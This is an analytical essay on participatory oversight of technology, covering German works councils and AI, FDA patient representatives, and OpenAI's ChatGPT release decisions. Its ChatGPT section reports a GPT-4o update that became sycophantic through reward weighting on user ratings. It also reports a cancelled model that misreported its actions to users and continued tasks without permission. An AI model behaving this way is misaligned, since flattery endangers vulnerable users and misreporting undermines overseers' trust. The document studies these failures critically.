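In its September 2026 proposals, the national employers' federation, the BDA, complained that works councils' rights were dangerously delaying changes such as the introduction of new work equipment. The Ostfriesen-Zeitung reported that the federation wants smaller councils and deadlines for reaching agreement. In especially urgent cases, it wants employers to be able to act provisionally without the council's consent or a decision from the conciliation board. Its president, Rainer Dulger, argued that jobs are at risk when companies lose orders and put off digitalisation.

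The president of the digital industry association Bitkom (2026) shares the employers' concern, and said in July that German labour law dates in outline from the 1950s and that companies now have to react much faster. The next day the government announced a package of reforms that would simplify the introduction of software and AI. The law firm Orrick's *German Government Reform Package* (2026) explains that the government does not want to question co-determination in principle and has left the detailed proposals to be worked out with unions and employers. Unions and employers have not yet agreed on them. In December 2026, *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* reported that the two sides had agreed a common position on the economic opportunities of AI but not on the role of co-determination.

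IG Metall rejected the employers' proposals the day after they appeared. In Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *IG Metall*, board member André Arenz said that councils protect employees' health and stop management from making decisions alone at the workforce's expense. He also argued that companies with co-determination do better work and are demonstrably better prepared for the future. The union also wants to modernise the Act, but by extending employees' rights.

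Neither news report contains a figure for the delay that councils cause. PwC and Orrick, which both advise companies, write that the consent rule often delays projects or can do so. They may well have seen this happen, but they do not measure it. The Weizenbaum surveys do not provide a figure either. Managers in those surveys most often named data protection (60%) and data quality (54%) as difficulties in 2025, but the published list of ten difficulties does not include negotiations with the council. The researchers also did not survey any establishments without a council for comparison.

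The surveys offer some indirect evidence. AI was in regular use in 62% of these establishments in 2025, so a consent requirement does not keep it out. Among German companies with at least 20 employees, with or without a council, AI use rose from 17% to 41% in a year under the law that employers want to change, according to Bitkom's *Digitalisierung der Wirtschaft* (2026). The two surveys define AI differently and cover companies of different sizes, so comparing them does not show that councils speed up adoption.

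Some establishments tried AI and gave it up, most often in IT (40 establishments), personnel work (21) and purchasing (15). Krzywdzinski and Wotschack attribute this to excessive expectations and do not mention objections from councils. If councils had caused many of these failures, the rate of abandonment should be clearly higher in personnel work, where employees have most to fear from monitoring. By a rough calculation from the survey's figures, it was only slightly higher, with about 19 establishments giving up an AI application in personnel work for every 100 still using or piloting one, against 17 in IT. These figures don't cover systems that managers never proposed because they expected a refusal.

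Delay has some value to the staff if the insurer and its council use the time to settle who may read employees' prompts. Deadlines could reduce the time lost to finding a meeting date without taking away consent. The Act already sets a deadline for hiring in larger companies, where a council that does not object within a week counts as having agreed. A week would be too short for members who first have to find an expert, but some limit seems reasonable.

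Provisional introduction would change the council's position more. The Act lets employers make urgent hires provisionally, and they can usually reverse an appointment. With an AI assistant, the employer could collect months of data about individuals and reorganise their work before the board meets. A possible compromise is to let the employer start provisionally only if it keeps no records that identify employees. The insurer could then test whether the assistant drafts good letters while the dispute about monitoring continues. Either way, an insurer waiting two months for an office assistant is in a different position from a developer competing to release a frontier model.

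### Do companies with co-determination digitalise better?

Arenz's claim that co-determination helps business has some recent support from Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's *Mitbestimmte Unternehmen sind bei Digitalisierung erfolgreicher* (2026), a press release of 5 October, but the research concerns employee seats on supervisory boards, not works councils. Large German companies have a supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the management. IAB-Forum's *Codetermination at plant level* distinguishes the employee seats on these boards from works councils, which deal with economic, social and staff matters in the workplace.

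Marc Steffen Rapp and Michael Wolff, professors at the universities of Marburg and Göttingen, led the research. Their team studied 252 listed German companies between 2010 and 2020, of which 111 had employee representatives on the supervisory board. German law requires these representatives to hold a third of the seats in companies with more than 500 employees and half in those with more than 2,000, so a comparison within Germany would partly compare large companies with small ones. The researchers therefore matched the German companies with 252 from other European countries that had no co-determination but were similar in size, industry and range of business.

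They then combined four measures into one score: digital technology and patents, the share of revenue from digital products and services, whether the executive board had a chief digital officer, and digital skills. Companies with employee representatives averaged 0.13, significantly more than companies without them. The advantage was largest in companies with many lines of business or widely spread ownership.

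The design is better than a simple comparison, but it does not establish that employee seats caused the higher scores. All the companies with co-determination were German and all the matched companies were foreign, so national differences in industry, education or patenting could account for part of the result. Matching on size and industry also cannot remove differences the researchers did not measure. Some companies avoid board-level co-determination by adopting a European legal form, as Orrick explains, and their owners may differ in other ways too. Comparing German companies just above and just below the legal thresholds would give stronger evidence.

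The foundation that published the finding is not neutral. It describes itself as the co-determination, research and scholarship organisation of the DGB, Germany's trade union federation, and one of its institutes funded the study. In the same press release, the foundation warns that a planned European company form threatens co-determination. This is a reason to check the method, though university researchers did the work and the foundation has also published results less favourable to co-determination. For example, Scholz and Armeli (2026), in *Ökonomische Effekte der Unternehmensmitbestimmung*, reviewed research on board-level co-determination for the foundation. They counted 21 studies with positive effects, 21 with neither positive nor negative effects, 9 with both, and 12 with negative effects, mainly on how investors value companies.

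On this evidence, board seats are at least compatible with successful digitalisation. The evidence has very little bearing on the employers' complaint, because a company can hold many digital patents and still wait months for its works council to approve a chatbot. The data also end in 2020, before companies began to use systems such as ChatGPT.

### Who the council leaves out

Works councils avoid several problems that make it hard to give affected people a binding say. The employer knows who works in the establishment, so the list of voters is complete. Employees elect their representatives for four years and can replace them. The members do council work during paid hours, and the employer pays for the training they need. The employer can dismiss members only in exceptional circumstances, so they can oppose management without risking their jobs. A council also deals with one system after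 another, which gives its members experience and a reason to stay on workable terms with the employer. Amsterdam's Participation Council had few of these advantages.

Most German establishments have no works council, however, so their employees cannot use the consent right. Article 26(7) of the EU AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system on them at work, but not to consult them or get their consent. The Act allows member states to keep or adopt stronger protection. The EU has also postponed the duty to inform until December 2027.

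Employees with a council may also face decisions that one company cannot settle. Ernesto Klengel, who directs a labour law institute at the Hans Böckler Foundation, supports co-determination, but he argues in *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen* (2026) that councils cannot manage the risks of AI alone and will need standards that apply beyond the individual company. A council at the insurer can negotiate how the assistant is set up but has little influence over the developer that trained it.

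Job applicants cannot vote in works council elections, even though an employer's software may wrongly reject them. About 11% of the establishments in the 2025 Weizenbaum survey used AI to preselect applications. A works council has rights over the criteria an employer uses to select people, including when AI helps to draw them up. But existing employees elect the council, and they may prefer rules that favour internal candidates.

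The insurer's customers have no vote either, and the agreement that protects its staff could harm those customers. If the insurer deletes employees' prompts after 30 days, managers cannot use old prompts to judge a clerk's work. But a customer who challenges a refused claim three months later may need those prompts to show that the assistant left out an important fact. The council could ask the insurer to keep prompts longer for the customer's sake, but that would expose the employees who elected it to longer monitoring.

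## Patient representatives in US drug and device approval

A company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug in the United States. The FDA also authorises many medical devices. In difficult cases it can consult an advisory committee of outside experts, and since the early 1990s it has appointed patients to these committees. On drug committees, the patients vote alongside the scientists. The agency makes the final decision, so patients can only advise, as Amsterdam's benefit recipients did, but they sit on the committee that gives the advice. Researchers have since counted votes and traced money. The history of the arrangement also includes two cases in which patient groups wanted a drug released and most of the experts did not.

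### From AIDS protests to a seat on the committee

In the 1980s people with AIDS had hardly any treatments, and many would not live to see the end of a trial. The sociologist Steven Epstein's 1995 study of lay expertise described how activists taught themselves enough virology, statistics and trial design to argue with researchers. Researchers often excluded people who took other medicines, because a uniform group gives cleaner results. The activists replied that researchers would learn little about ordinary patients this way, since those patients often took several drugs. They also warned that desperate participants would secretly break the rules, for example by sharing pills so that everyone got some of the real drug. Some statisticians already held similar views. Trials began to admit a wider range of people, and activists won seats on committees that planned federally funded AIDS research.

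The FDA's AIDS office began the agency's patient engagement in 1988, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Role of Patient Advocacy in the AdComm Process*. The agency has appointed patients to advisory committees since 1991 (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026, *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*).

AIDS activists sometimes disagreed about how quickly the FDA should approve drugs. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, which had grown out of the protest group ACT UP, asked the FDA to require a larger trial before it approved the HIV drug saquinavir. Other activists objected to any delay, so no single representative could have spoken for both sides.

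### How the programme works

If the FDA expects a difficult application for an ovarian cancer drug, it looks for someone who has had the disease or been the main carer for a patient. The FDA requires this person to know about most of the available treatments, be willing to speak in public and be able to represent other patients' concerns objectively. They do not need scientific training.

The agency trains its representatives and usually appoints them as special government employees. They can then see confidential data, and federal ethics rules apply to them. Before they start work, the agency screens them for conflicts of interest, such as owning shares in a company the decision could affect. Two to three weeks before a meeting, the agency sends them information on the product, and staff answer their questions. The agency pays them for their time at the meeting and covers travel for those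 who live far away. They serve four-year terms, though the agency never calls on some of them.

At the meeting, the patient can raise matters that trial statistics may miss. An older FDA brochure gives the example of whether fatigue from a treatment would limit its usefulness to patients.

Patient representatives vote on FDA committees that review drugs and biologics (medicines made from living sources, such as vaccines), but they sit on medical device panels without a vote. Milken Institute's *Optimizing FDA Advisory Committees* (2024) incorrectly calls them all non-voting, but it fairly criticizes the committees' charters for not defining the patient representative's role or when a committee will involve a patient representative. The difference in voting rights matters for AI because the FDA regulates medical software as a device.

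Even on a drug committee, the patient representative has only one vote. The typical committee between 2017 and 2021 had 15 members, according to *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*.

### How much the votes count

The FDA usually does what its advisory committees recommend. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) compared 298 committee votes from 2010 to 2021 with the agency's later actions and found that 262 (88%) matched. Two earlier studies cited in the paper found that the agency disagreed with its committees in 22% and 28% of cases. A match does not prove that the vote affected the agency's decision. The members may have predicted what the agency was going to do, and the agency chooses the members and words the questions.

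A committee's support predicted the FDA's decision better than its opposition did. By November 2022 the FDA had approved 142 of the 147 new drugs that committees had supported and 20 of the 60 they had opposed. Many of those 20 approvals came years after the vote, when new evidence may have been available, but the FDA rarely asked the committee to review the drug again.

The FDA has also been consulting its committees less. Daval and colleagues counted 50 committee meetings on drugs in 2012 and 18 in 2021. Leah Rand, a researcher at Harvard Medical School, said in Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug-approval hearings?* (December 2025) that the current administration had cancelled nearly all such meetings. The agency can avoid unwelcome advice by not holding a meeting, which a German employer cannot do with its works council.

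Officials and advisers disagree about how much an advisory committee's vote should count. In 2023 Robert Califf, then the FDA's commissioner, said that the approval decision "should be made by full-time civil servants". The consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills criticised his remarks. In a survey reported in HBW Insight's *US FDA Advisory Committee Members Say Votes Should More Directly Affect Agency*, many committee members thought an overwhelmingly negative vote should prevent approval.

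Patient representatives are somewhat more likely to vote for approval than the experts they sit with. In votes on drugs and biologics between 1997 and 2012, patient representatives without a financial conflict voted yes 68% of the time, compared with 63% for experts and 56% for consumer representatives, who speak for the general public. The gap between patient representatives and experts widens when the comparison is limited to drugs on which members disagreed. If an expert had a 50% chance of voting yes on such a drug, a patient representative had about a 69% chance. Patient representatives clearly bring a different view, but they also vote no quite often.

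### Eteplirsen

Duchenne muscular dystrophy mainly affects boys, whose bodies make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle. Most lose the ability to walk by their early teens, and many die in their twenties or thirties. The company Sarepta designed the drug eteplirsen to help the roughly 13% of patients with certain mutations make a shortened form of dystrophin.

Sarepta's main study had only 12 boys. Some received a placebo for the first 24 weeks, but then all took the drug, so the company had to compare their later progress with old records of untreated boys. That comparison is weak evidence because the disease advances at different speeds in different boys, and a boy's score on a walking test depends partly on how hard he tries. In a second study, the average dystrophin level in another 12 boys rose over 48 weeks from 0.16% of normal to 0.44%, but nobody knew whether such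 a small rise would help them.

In April 2016 dozens of patients, parents and doctors asked the FDA's committee to support the drug. The members voted seven to three against full approval, with three abstentions. They then considered accelerated approval, which allows the FDA to approve a drug for a serious disease on indirect evidence, such as a protein level, if the company then tests whether patients benefit. BioWorld's *FDA to advisory committees* reports that they voted eight to five against this too. The agency's reviewers also opposed approval, but Janet Woodcock, who ran its drug centre, overruled them. Califf let her decision stand, and the drug received accelerated approval in September 2016.

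The families and the experts could have interpreted the evidence the same way and still disagreed about approval. If the drug had, say, a one in four chance of working and few side effects, a parent whose son would stop walking within two years might sensibly take that chance, because a better trial would come too late for him. The FDA also had to consider later patients, who need to know whether the drug works, and the precedent that approval would set for other companies. A treatment that cost around $300,000 a year could take money from care known to help.

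The families knew far more than the committee about how a delay would harm them, but their experience was poor evidence of whether the drug worked, since no parent could see how their son would have done without it. The FDA told Sarepta to run a further trial, and the company missed the original 2021 deadline. European regulators refused the drug in 2018. Approval gave the boys a chance of benefit, but they and their doctors were left waiting years to learn whether the drug worked, which the committee had wanted to know before approval.

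### Aducanumab

Aducanumab, made by Biogen, clears a protein called amyloid from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen ran two large trials of the same design and stopped both in March 2019, when an early analysis suggested they would fail. After analysing more of the data, the company announced that one trial had succeeded. People on the high dose in that trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. The other trial showed no benefit. About a third of the people on the high dose had brain swelling, usually without symptoms.

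In November 2020 the FDA asked its committee whether it was reasonable to treat the successful trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members answered no and one was uncertain. Kanter and Mankowitz studied 234 voting meetings held from 2013 to 2022, and a patient representative attended 233 of them, so very probably one was on this committee and also declined to support the drug. The Alzheimer's Association, a charity with some funding from Biogen, campaigned for approval.

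The FDA granted aducanumab accelerated approval in June 2021 because the drug reduced amyloid, reasoning it had not asked its advisory committee to vote on. Three committee members resigned, as Pink Sheet's *US FDA, Advisory Committees Rarely Disagree* notes. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, later co-wrote Daval and colleagues' study of committee votes, so that study is not entirely the work of outsiders. Pressure from patients probably only partly explains the approval. A congressional inquiry later criticised the unusually close contact between FDA staff and Biogen, the drug's maker.

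Few patients received the drug after it was approved. Biogen first priced it at $56,000 a year, and in 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited coverage to people in clinical trials. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would discontinue the drug, for reasons it said were unrelated to safety or effectiveness. The committee was right that Biogen had not shown a benefit. But the campaigners' underlying hope had some basis, because a later trial of a similar drug, lecanemab, found that it modestly slowed decline.

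In both cases the campaigners wanted release sooner than the experts did, the reverse of what happened in Amsterdam. The most likely explanation for the difference is what each group stood to gain. A patient with a fatal disease may benefit from a new drug and can refuse to take it, whereas a welfare applicant could not refuse Smart Check and might only notice it when an investigator contacted them. ChatGPT users, who choose the product themselves, have likewise asked to keep a version that worried safety advisers. Asking the people affected therefore does not reliably make release slower or safer.

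### Industry money

Companies have good reason to support patients who want their products. Kanter and Mankowitz checked which organisations the patient and consumer representatives at those 234 meetings belonged to, and who funded those organisations. At 38% of the meetings, at least one representative was active in a group that received money from drug companies that year. At 11%, the donors included the company whose drug the committee was reviewing. The true figures are probably higher, because the researchers could count only the donors they found.

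The FDA's screening is better at finding personal investments than this kind of tie. The section of its disclosure form that might reveal a charity's donors, headed "Other Involvements", makes up about 2% of the form and does not explicitly mention organisations. At meetings, representatives often did not disclose ties to groups funded by the drug's maker. The agency may still have known about some of these ties, because it can authorise a member to take part despite an apparent lack of impartiality. It has never published those authorisations.

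A financial tie to industry does not prove that money changed a vote. Patients who know enough to serve have often learned it through an advocacy group, and past studies found that between 68% and 83% of such groups take industry money. A group may favour a drug because its members need it, and the company may fund the group for the same reason. In the votes from 1997 to 2012, patient representatives with a declared financial conflict voted yes 86% of the time, compared with 68% for those without one, but the 86% is based on only about a dozen votes.

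Members of the public who speak at the meetings are much less balanced as a group than the representatives. Rand and colleagues studied 1,481 statements at 161 meetings between 2015 and 2023. Among patients who had taken the drug and their relatives, 99% recommended approval. Of all patients and relatives who spoke, 44% disclosed a conflict of interest, usually travel paid for by a company or other sponsor. Rand told the Harvard Gazette that people with bad experiences of a drug may be missing from the hearings. Most of the opposition came from organisations not tied to one disease, such as Public Citizen, and 72% of their speakers opposed approval.

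One proposal is to ban speakers with industry funding. *FDA Advisory Committees and Industry-Funded Patient Advocacy*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, describes a complete ban as hard to justify on practical and legal grounds. A ban would also exclude patients who cannot afford the journey. The FDA would do better to invite a random selection of trial participants, including some who stopped taking the drug, and pay their fares itself.

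Consumer seats do not solve the problem either. Several speakers at an FDA listening session in June 2024 complained that many of these seats were empty or had gone to people with ties to industry, universities or patient groups (Sutter 2024, *Advisory Committee Consumer Reps Often Fail To Represent Consumer Interests*).

### Asking about AI therapists

In November 2025 the FDA consulted its Digital Health Advisory Committee about therapy chatbots. By then the agency had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that used AI, but none that used generative AI, which produces text or images, for a mental-health condition.

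The FDA's *Panel Roster Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) lists 11 outside members, mostly doctors and specialists in digital health or psychology. Two worked for mental-health organisations. One member, a university researcher in biomedical informatics, represented consumers, and none is listed as a patient representative. Some members may have had depression, but the FDA had not appointed them to speak for people who have it. The FDA's *Charter Digital Health Advisory Committee* gives consumer representatives no vote, though this made no difference at this meeting because the committee discussed the questions without voting.

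The questions concerned an imaginary product, which FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes. A doctor prescribes a chatbot to an adult with major depression who has repeatedly refused therapy but is willing to try software. The FDA asked about the benefits and risks, the evidence a maker should provide before sale, the monitoring it should do afterwards and the wording of the label. It then asked about wider uses. It did not ask whether such a product should be on sale at all, though members could set conditions so demanding that no current product would meet them. Their answers, mainly as given in FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), were as follows:

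| Proposed use | Committee's view |
|---|---|
| On prescription, for adults with diagnosed depression | Could widen access and shorten waits, but needs strong trials and close monitoring after release |
| Without prescription, for adults already diagnosed | Only for mild depression, with evidence as strong as for supervised use |
| Without prescription, diagnosing and treating depression by itself | Much riskier, because current AI cannot reliably rule out other illnesses or detect suicidal intent |
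| The same, for several conditions | The highest risk of all |
| For children and adolescents | On prescription, only with large trials in that age group and constant oversight by clinicians; strong discomfort with any use without prescription |

The members also wanted trials to compare the chatbot with something better than a waiting list. People on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment, so almost any attention can look effective by comparison.

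Sixteen presentations came from the public, at least six of them from companies. Sneha Dave, a patient advocate who runs Generation Patient, asked the FDA to regulate AI companions as medical devices, because many young people with chronic conditions use them and nobody has shown that they are safe. She wanted more caution, unlike the campaigners for eteplirsen and aducanumab. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth College, whose chatbot Therabot had reduced symptoms in a randomised trial, warned against rigid prescription-only rules when so many people already use general chatbots without supervision.

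The minutes do not identify any speaker as a person with depression who had used a therapy chatbot. Such a person could have told the committee why they refused therapy, and whether they would press the emergency button members suggested if they were in a crisis. Both answers matter to the decision on release because the case for the product depends on reaching people who avoid therapists, and its safety depends partly on what those people do when they get worse.

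No product was awaiting a decision, so the advice did not lead directly to an approval or a refusal. In June 2026 the FDA's page for the committee still listed the November meeting as the most recent. Neither summary of the meeting includes a commitment by the agency to a reply, a new rule or a date.

### A similar programme for AI

The Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation, wants the government to adapt the FDA's programme to AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a housing voucher or bail. Its proposal, Anna Lenhart's *A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems* (June 2026), has three parts. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's buying, would try out representatives when buying such systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would involve them in writing standards. Congress could add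 a flexible version of the programme to new laws on AI.

Lenhart wants decision subjects to take part throughout design and deployment. They would help choose measures of fairness, assess possible harms, and work out how people can challenge a decision and what the deployer must disclose. In Amsterdam, the city itself chose the fairness measure for Smart Check. Representatives who helped make that choice would come close to setting a release threshold. But the FDA programme that Lenhart takes as a model gives patients no power to stop a product. A programme that copied it would leave officials to decide whether to buy a system, and giving representatives a veto would require a separate rule.

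The proposal is one of ten that the Federation published with support from the Kapor Foundation, and another deals more directly with release. *Americans Would Trust AI More If Fairness Was Guaranteed* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) explains that Nicole Ozer and Brady Hirsch urge state leaders to ask why and whether to use AI before they ask how. Representatives who join after an agency has invited bids would probably be too late for that question, and they would have more influence if they took part when the agency first described the problem it wanted to solve.

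Lenhart acknowledges that drugs and AI systems differ in scope and impact, and some differences would make the representatives' job much harder. A drug stays the same after approval, whereas a supplier can update an AI system every month and an agency can change the score at which the system flags people. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, told the November meeting that evaluating constantly changing systems was nearly impossible. The FDA partly addresses this problem for medical devices by letting manufacturers set out planned changes in advance. Public buyers could demand such a plan from AI suppliers and call the representatives back for any change outside it.

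Recruiting representatives would also be harder. The FDA can find someone with ovarian cancer through a clinic or a patient group, but nearly any adult might apply for a job, and people often do not know when software has rejected them. Organisations that represent tenants or job seekers could suggest names. These organisations could then receive money from suppliers, as patient groups do from drug companies, so the programme would need to check their donors from the start.

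Patient representatives also have trial results to discuss, usually comparing people who took the drug with people who did not. An agency buying software may have little more than the supplier's own accuracy figures. GSA and NIST's AI centre have begun working together on testing systems before agencies use them, which could help if the tests covered wrongful rejections as well as speed and security.

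The largest difference is that a company cannot legally sell a new drug in the United States without the FDA's approval, so even advice to the agency can affect whether anyone gets the drug. GSA can only decline to buy a system for the government, and the supplier can still sell it to private landlords and employers. NIST's standards are mostly voluntary. Only the third part of the proposal, new legislation, could give the representatives a role in a body that can keep a system off the market.

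## Three ChatGPT decisions: what users wanted and what advisers warned

OpenAI develops ChatGPT and offers it directly to the public, so one company decides what to build and when to release it. It needed nobody else's consent for the three decisions described here. It knew a great deal about what users liked from ratings, usage figures and, at times, loud protest. Its in-house expert testers and outside council of advisers had doubts about two of the three decisions.

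### The update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by four former US government technologists, collects examples. In one, a user reported having stopped their medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

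The update had passed a review with several steps, which the company set out a week later in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025):

1. Automated tests measured the model's performance on sets of questions about maths, coding, conversation and personality.
2. OpenAI's own model designers spent time chatting with it to judge whether it behaved as the company intended. Staff call these sessions "vibe checks".
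3. Safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly checked whether a malicious user could misuse the model. They also covered its answers on subjects such as suicide. For the most advanced models and risky new products, OpenAI adds red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail.
4. In an A/B test, a small number of users got the new version while others kept the old one. OpenAI compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of replies, and how they used ChatGPT.

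The automated tests generally went well, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some designers thought the model felt slightly off and were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and none of the tests before launch measured it. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discourage it.

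OpenAI had to weigh users' apparent approval against a few testers' unease, and it chose to launch, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday, after two days of watching usage and feedback, staff saw that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

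The decision was more reasonable at the time than it looks now. Testers who judge by feel will often find something odd in a new version, and a company that held back every update for that reason would release very few. But OpenAI could have spent two weeks finding out what the testers disliked. The delay would have done little harm, because users already had a working model and the company expected the change to be fairly subtle.

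The users in the A/B test never gave an opinion on whether to release the update. They rated replies and kept chatting, and OpenAI inferred from this that people would want it. Users were more helpful after the launch, when they reported what ChatGPT had told them, and a single conversation about medication revealed more about the fault than a large number of ratings had.

### How thumbs-up data helped cause the fault

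OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring the replies they write to a prompt and making high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT about a plan to put their savings into a weak business idea. One reply praises the idea and another points out its flaws. In this invented example, the older signals give the praise 4 out of 10 and the criticism 7, while the signal from users' ratings gives the praise 9 and the criticism 5. If the older signals count for 80% of the total, the criticism scores higher, by 6.6 to 5.0. If the two count equally, the praise scores higher, by 6.5 to 6.0. A change in weighting can therefore make a model more flattering even though no one wanted that.

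OpenAI's early assessment was that something similar had happened. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial alone. Together they weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies.

The A/B test was badly suited to catching this fault because it also measured thumbs-up ratings, and a model trained partly to win users' approval would tend to score well on them. The test was too short to show whether the person with the business idea was still grateful a year later, and it collected no feedback from the spouse who shared the savings.

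### New release rules

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination (making things up), deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. Previously it had mostly used its tests for hallucination and deception to track progress. It also promised to test for sycophancy and to block launches over testers' negative impressions, even when A/B results looked good. In some cases, it would let volunteers try a model before release and give feedback. Their feedback is more useful than anonymous ratings because they can explain a problem in words, but volunteers are likely to be keen users, and OpenAI did not offer them a vote.

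Outsiders could not check whether the company kept these promises. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. The company also had not disclosed who approved the April launch or what results a model had to achieve.

There is now some evidence that bad behaviour can stop a launch. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model was less lazy than its predecessor but more deceptive. It was not always honest with users about which actions it had taken, and it continued with tasks without asking permission. The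 cancellation fits the 2025 rules, though OpenAI might have cancelled such a model without them. The company again made the decision internally.

### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o for most users. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote, "ok, we hear you all on 4o". He added that the company would watch how many people used the model when deciding when to retire it, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

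On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving most users 15 days' notice. OpenAI (2026) said that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Business and education customers could keep it in their customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's help pages. Shortly after the retirement, a petition to bring the model back had 21,900 signatures (GovTech, *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?*, 2026), but OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

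Campaigners in the #keep4o movement dispute the relevance of the 0.1% figure, objecting that most ChatGPT users have free accounts and could not choose GPT-4o (*#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE*, 2026). OpenAI's announcement does not specify which users it counted. If, hypothetically, only 5% of users could choose the model, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with the choice, which is still a small minority. The figure is also daily, so on most days it would leave out someone who used GPT-4o twice a week.

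OpenAI's own changes may have reduced the figure further. From September 2025 it moved some sensitive conversations to a different model, regardless of which model the user had picked, so people who wanted GPT-4o for emotional conversations had less reason to choose it. The campaigners call this a silent interception, although OpenAI had announced the plan on 2 September in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025).

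OpenAI wanted to concentrate on the models most people use, and low use is a fair reason to stop maintaining a product. But it is poor evidence of how much the remaining users will lose. Few visitors to a library need its wheelchair ramp, but closing it may keep those few out. Altman had announced in August that usage would matter, but neither that announcement nor the one in January gave a usage threshold for retiring the model, so users had none to argue over.

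### What the protesters wanted

Two studies of #keep4o posts describe users' reasons in more detail. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 13% described relying on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and about 27% expressed attachment to it as a companion. One person had used it as a partner in a creative business and lost it without warning. Another credited it with saving them from anxiety and depression.

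Wu collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. About 40% of those clear enough to analyse gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or for opposing changes to it, and a post could count under two headings:

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
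| No adequate replacement | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical value | 25% |
| Personalised help and a history of working together | 11% |

In 46% of the posts that contained a demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions, take responsibility for their effects or respond to users. In 42%, they asked it to restore or keep GPT-4o. So a large part of the protest was about how OpenAI makes such decisions, which a friendlier GPT-5 could not address. Lai also found that posts in which users complained of a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to contain the language of rights.

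Neither study can show what ChatGPT users in general wanted. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, which posted about ten times each. People who were glad to see GPT-4o go, or did not notice, had little reason to use the hashtag. Wu also used another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts and has so far published only preliminary checks of its accuracy.

The campaign's own evidence is weaker. The campaign surveyed 604 people and reports that 75% of users had more contact with other people because of GPT-4o, while 1% were worse off socially. People whom the model had helped were probably the most likely to answer. The campaigners also cite Lai's work as proof that removing choice makes people protest. They rely on a rise in rights-based language from 14.9% to 51.6%, but the higher figure comes from only 31 posts, and Lai calls the finding suggestive.

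### Attachment as evidence

OpenAI had reasons to worry about the attachment users described. It had listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist who spoke to Quiroz-Gutierrez, said a friendly chatbot might help isolated or neurodivergent people practise social skills, but that some users might grieve for GPT-4o as they would for a friend.

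This makes the protest hard to interpret. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can influence them to oppose its withdrawal. If that is right, strong protest may be a symptom of the problem OpenAI wanted to solve. But people also protest when a council closes a day centre that helps them. A user who depends on GPT-4o in a harmful way and a user who benefits from it could write the same post.

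To tell them apart, researchers would have to follow users for months and compare their sleep, work and friendships with those of similar people using other models. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o's retirement cited no such study. It also did not give dependence as a reason, so users had no chance to answer that argument.

If many users were unhealthily dependent, that also strengthened the case for withdrawing the model slowly, as doctors often do with a drug that patients have come to rely on. Two weeks was a short time for the people OpenAI was most worried about. Its business customers, who were probably less attached, got longer.

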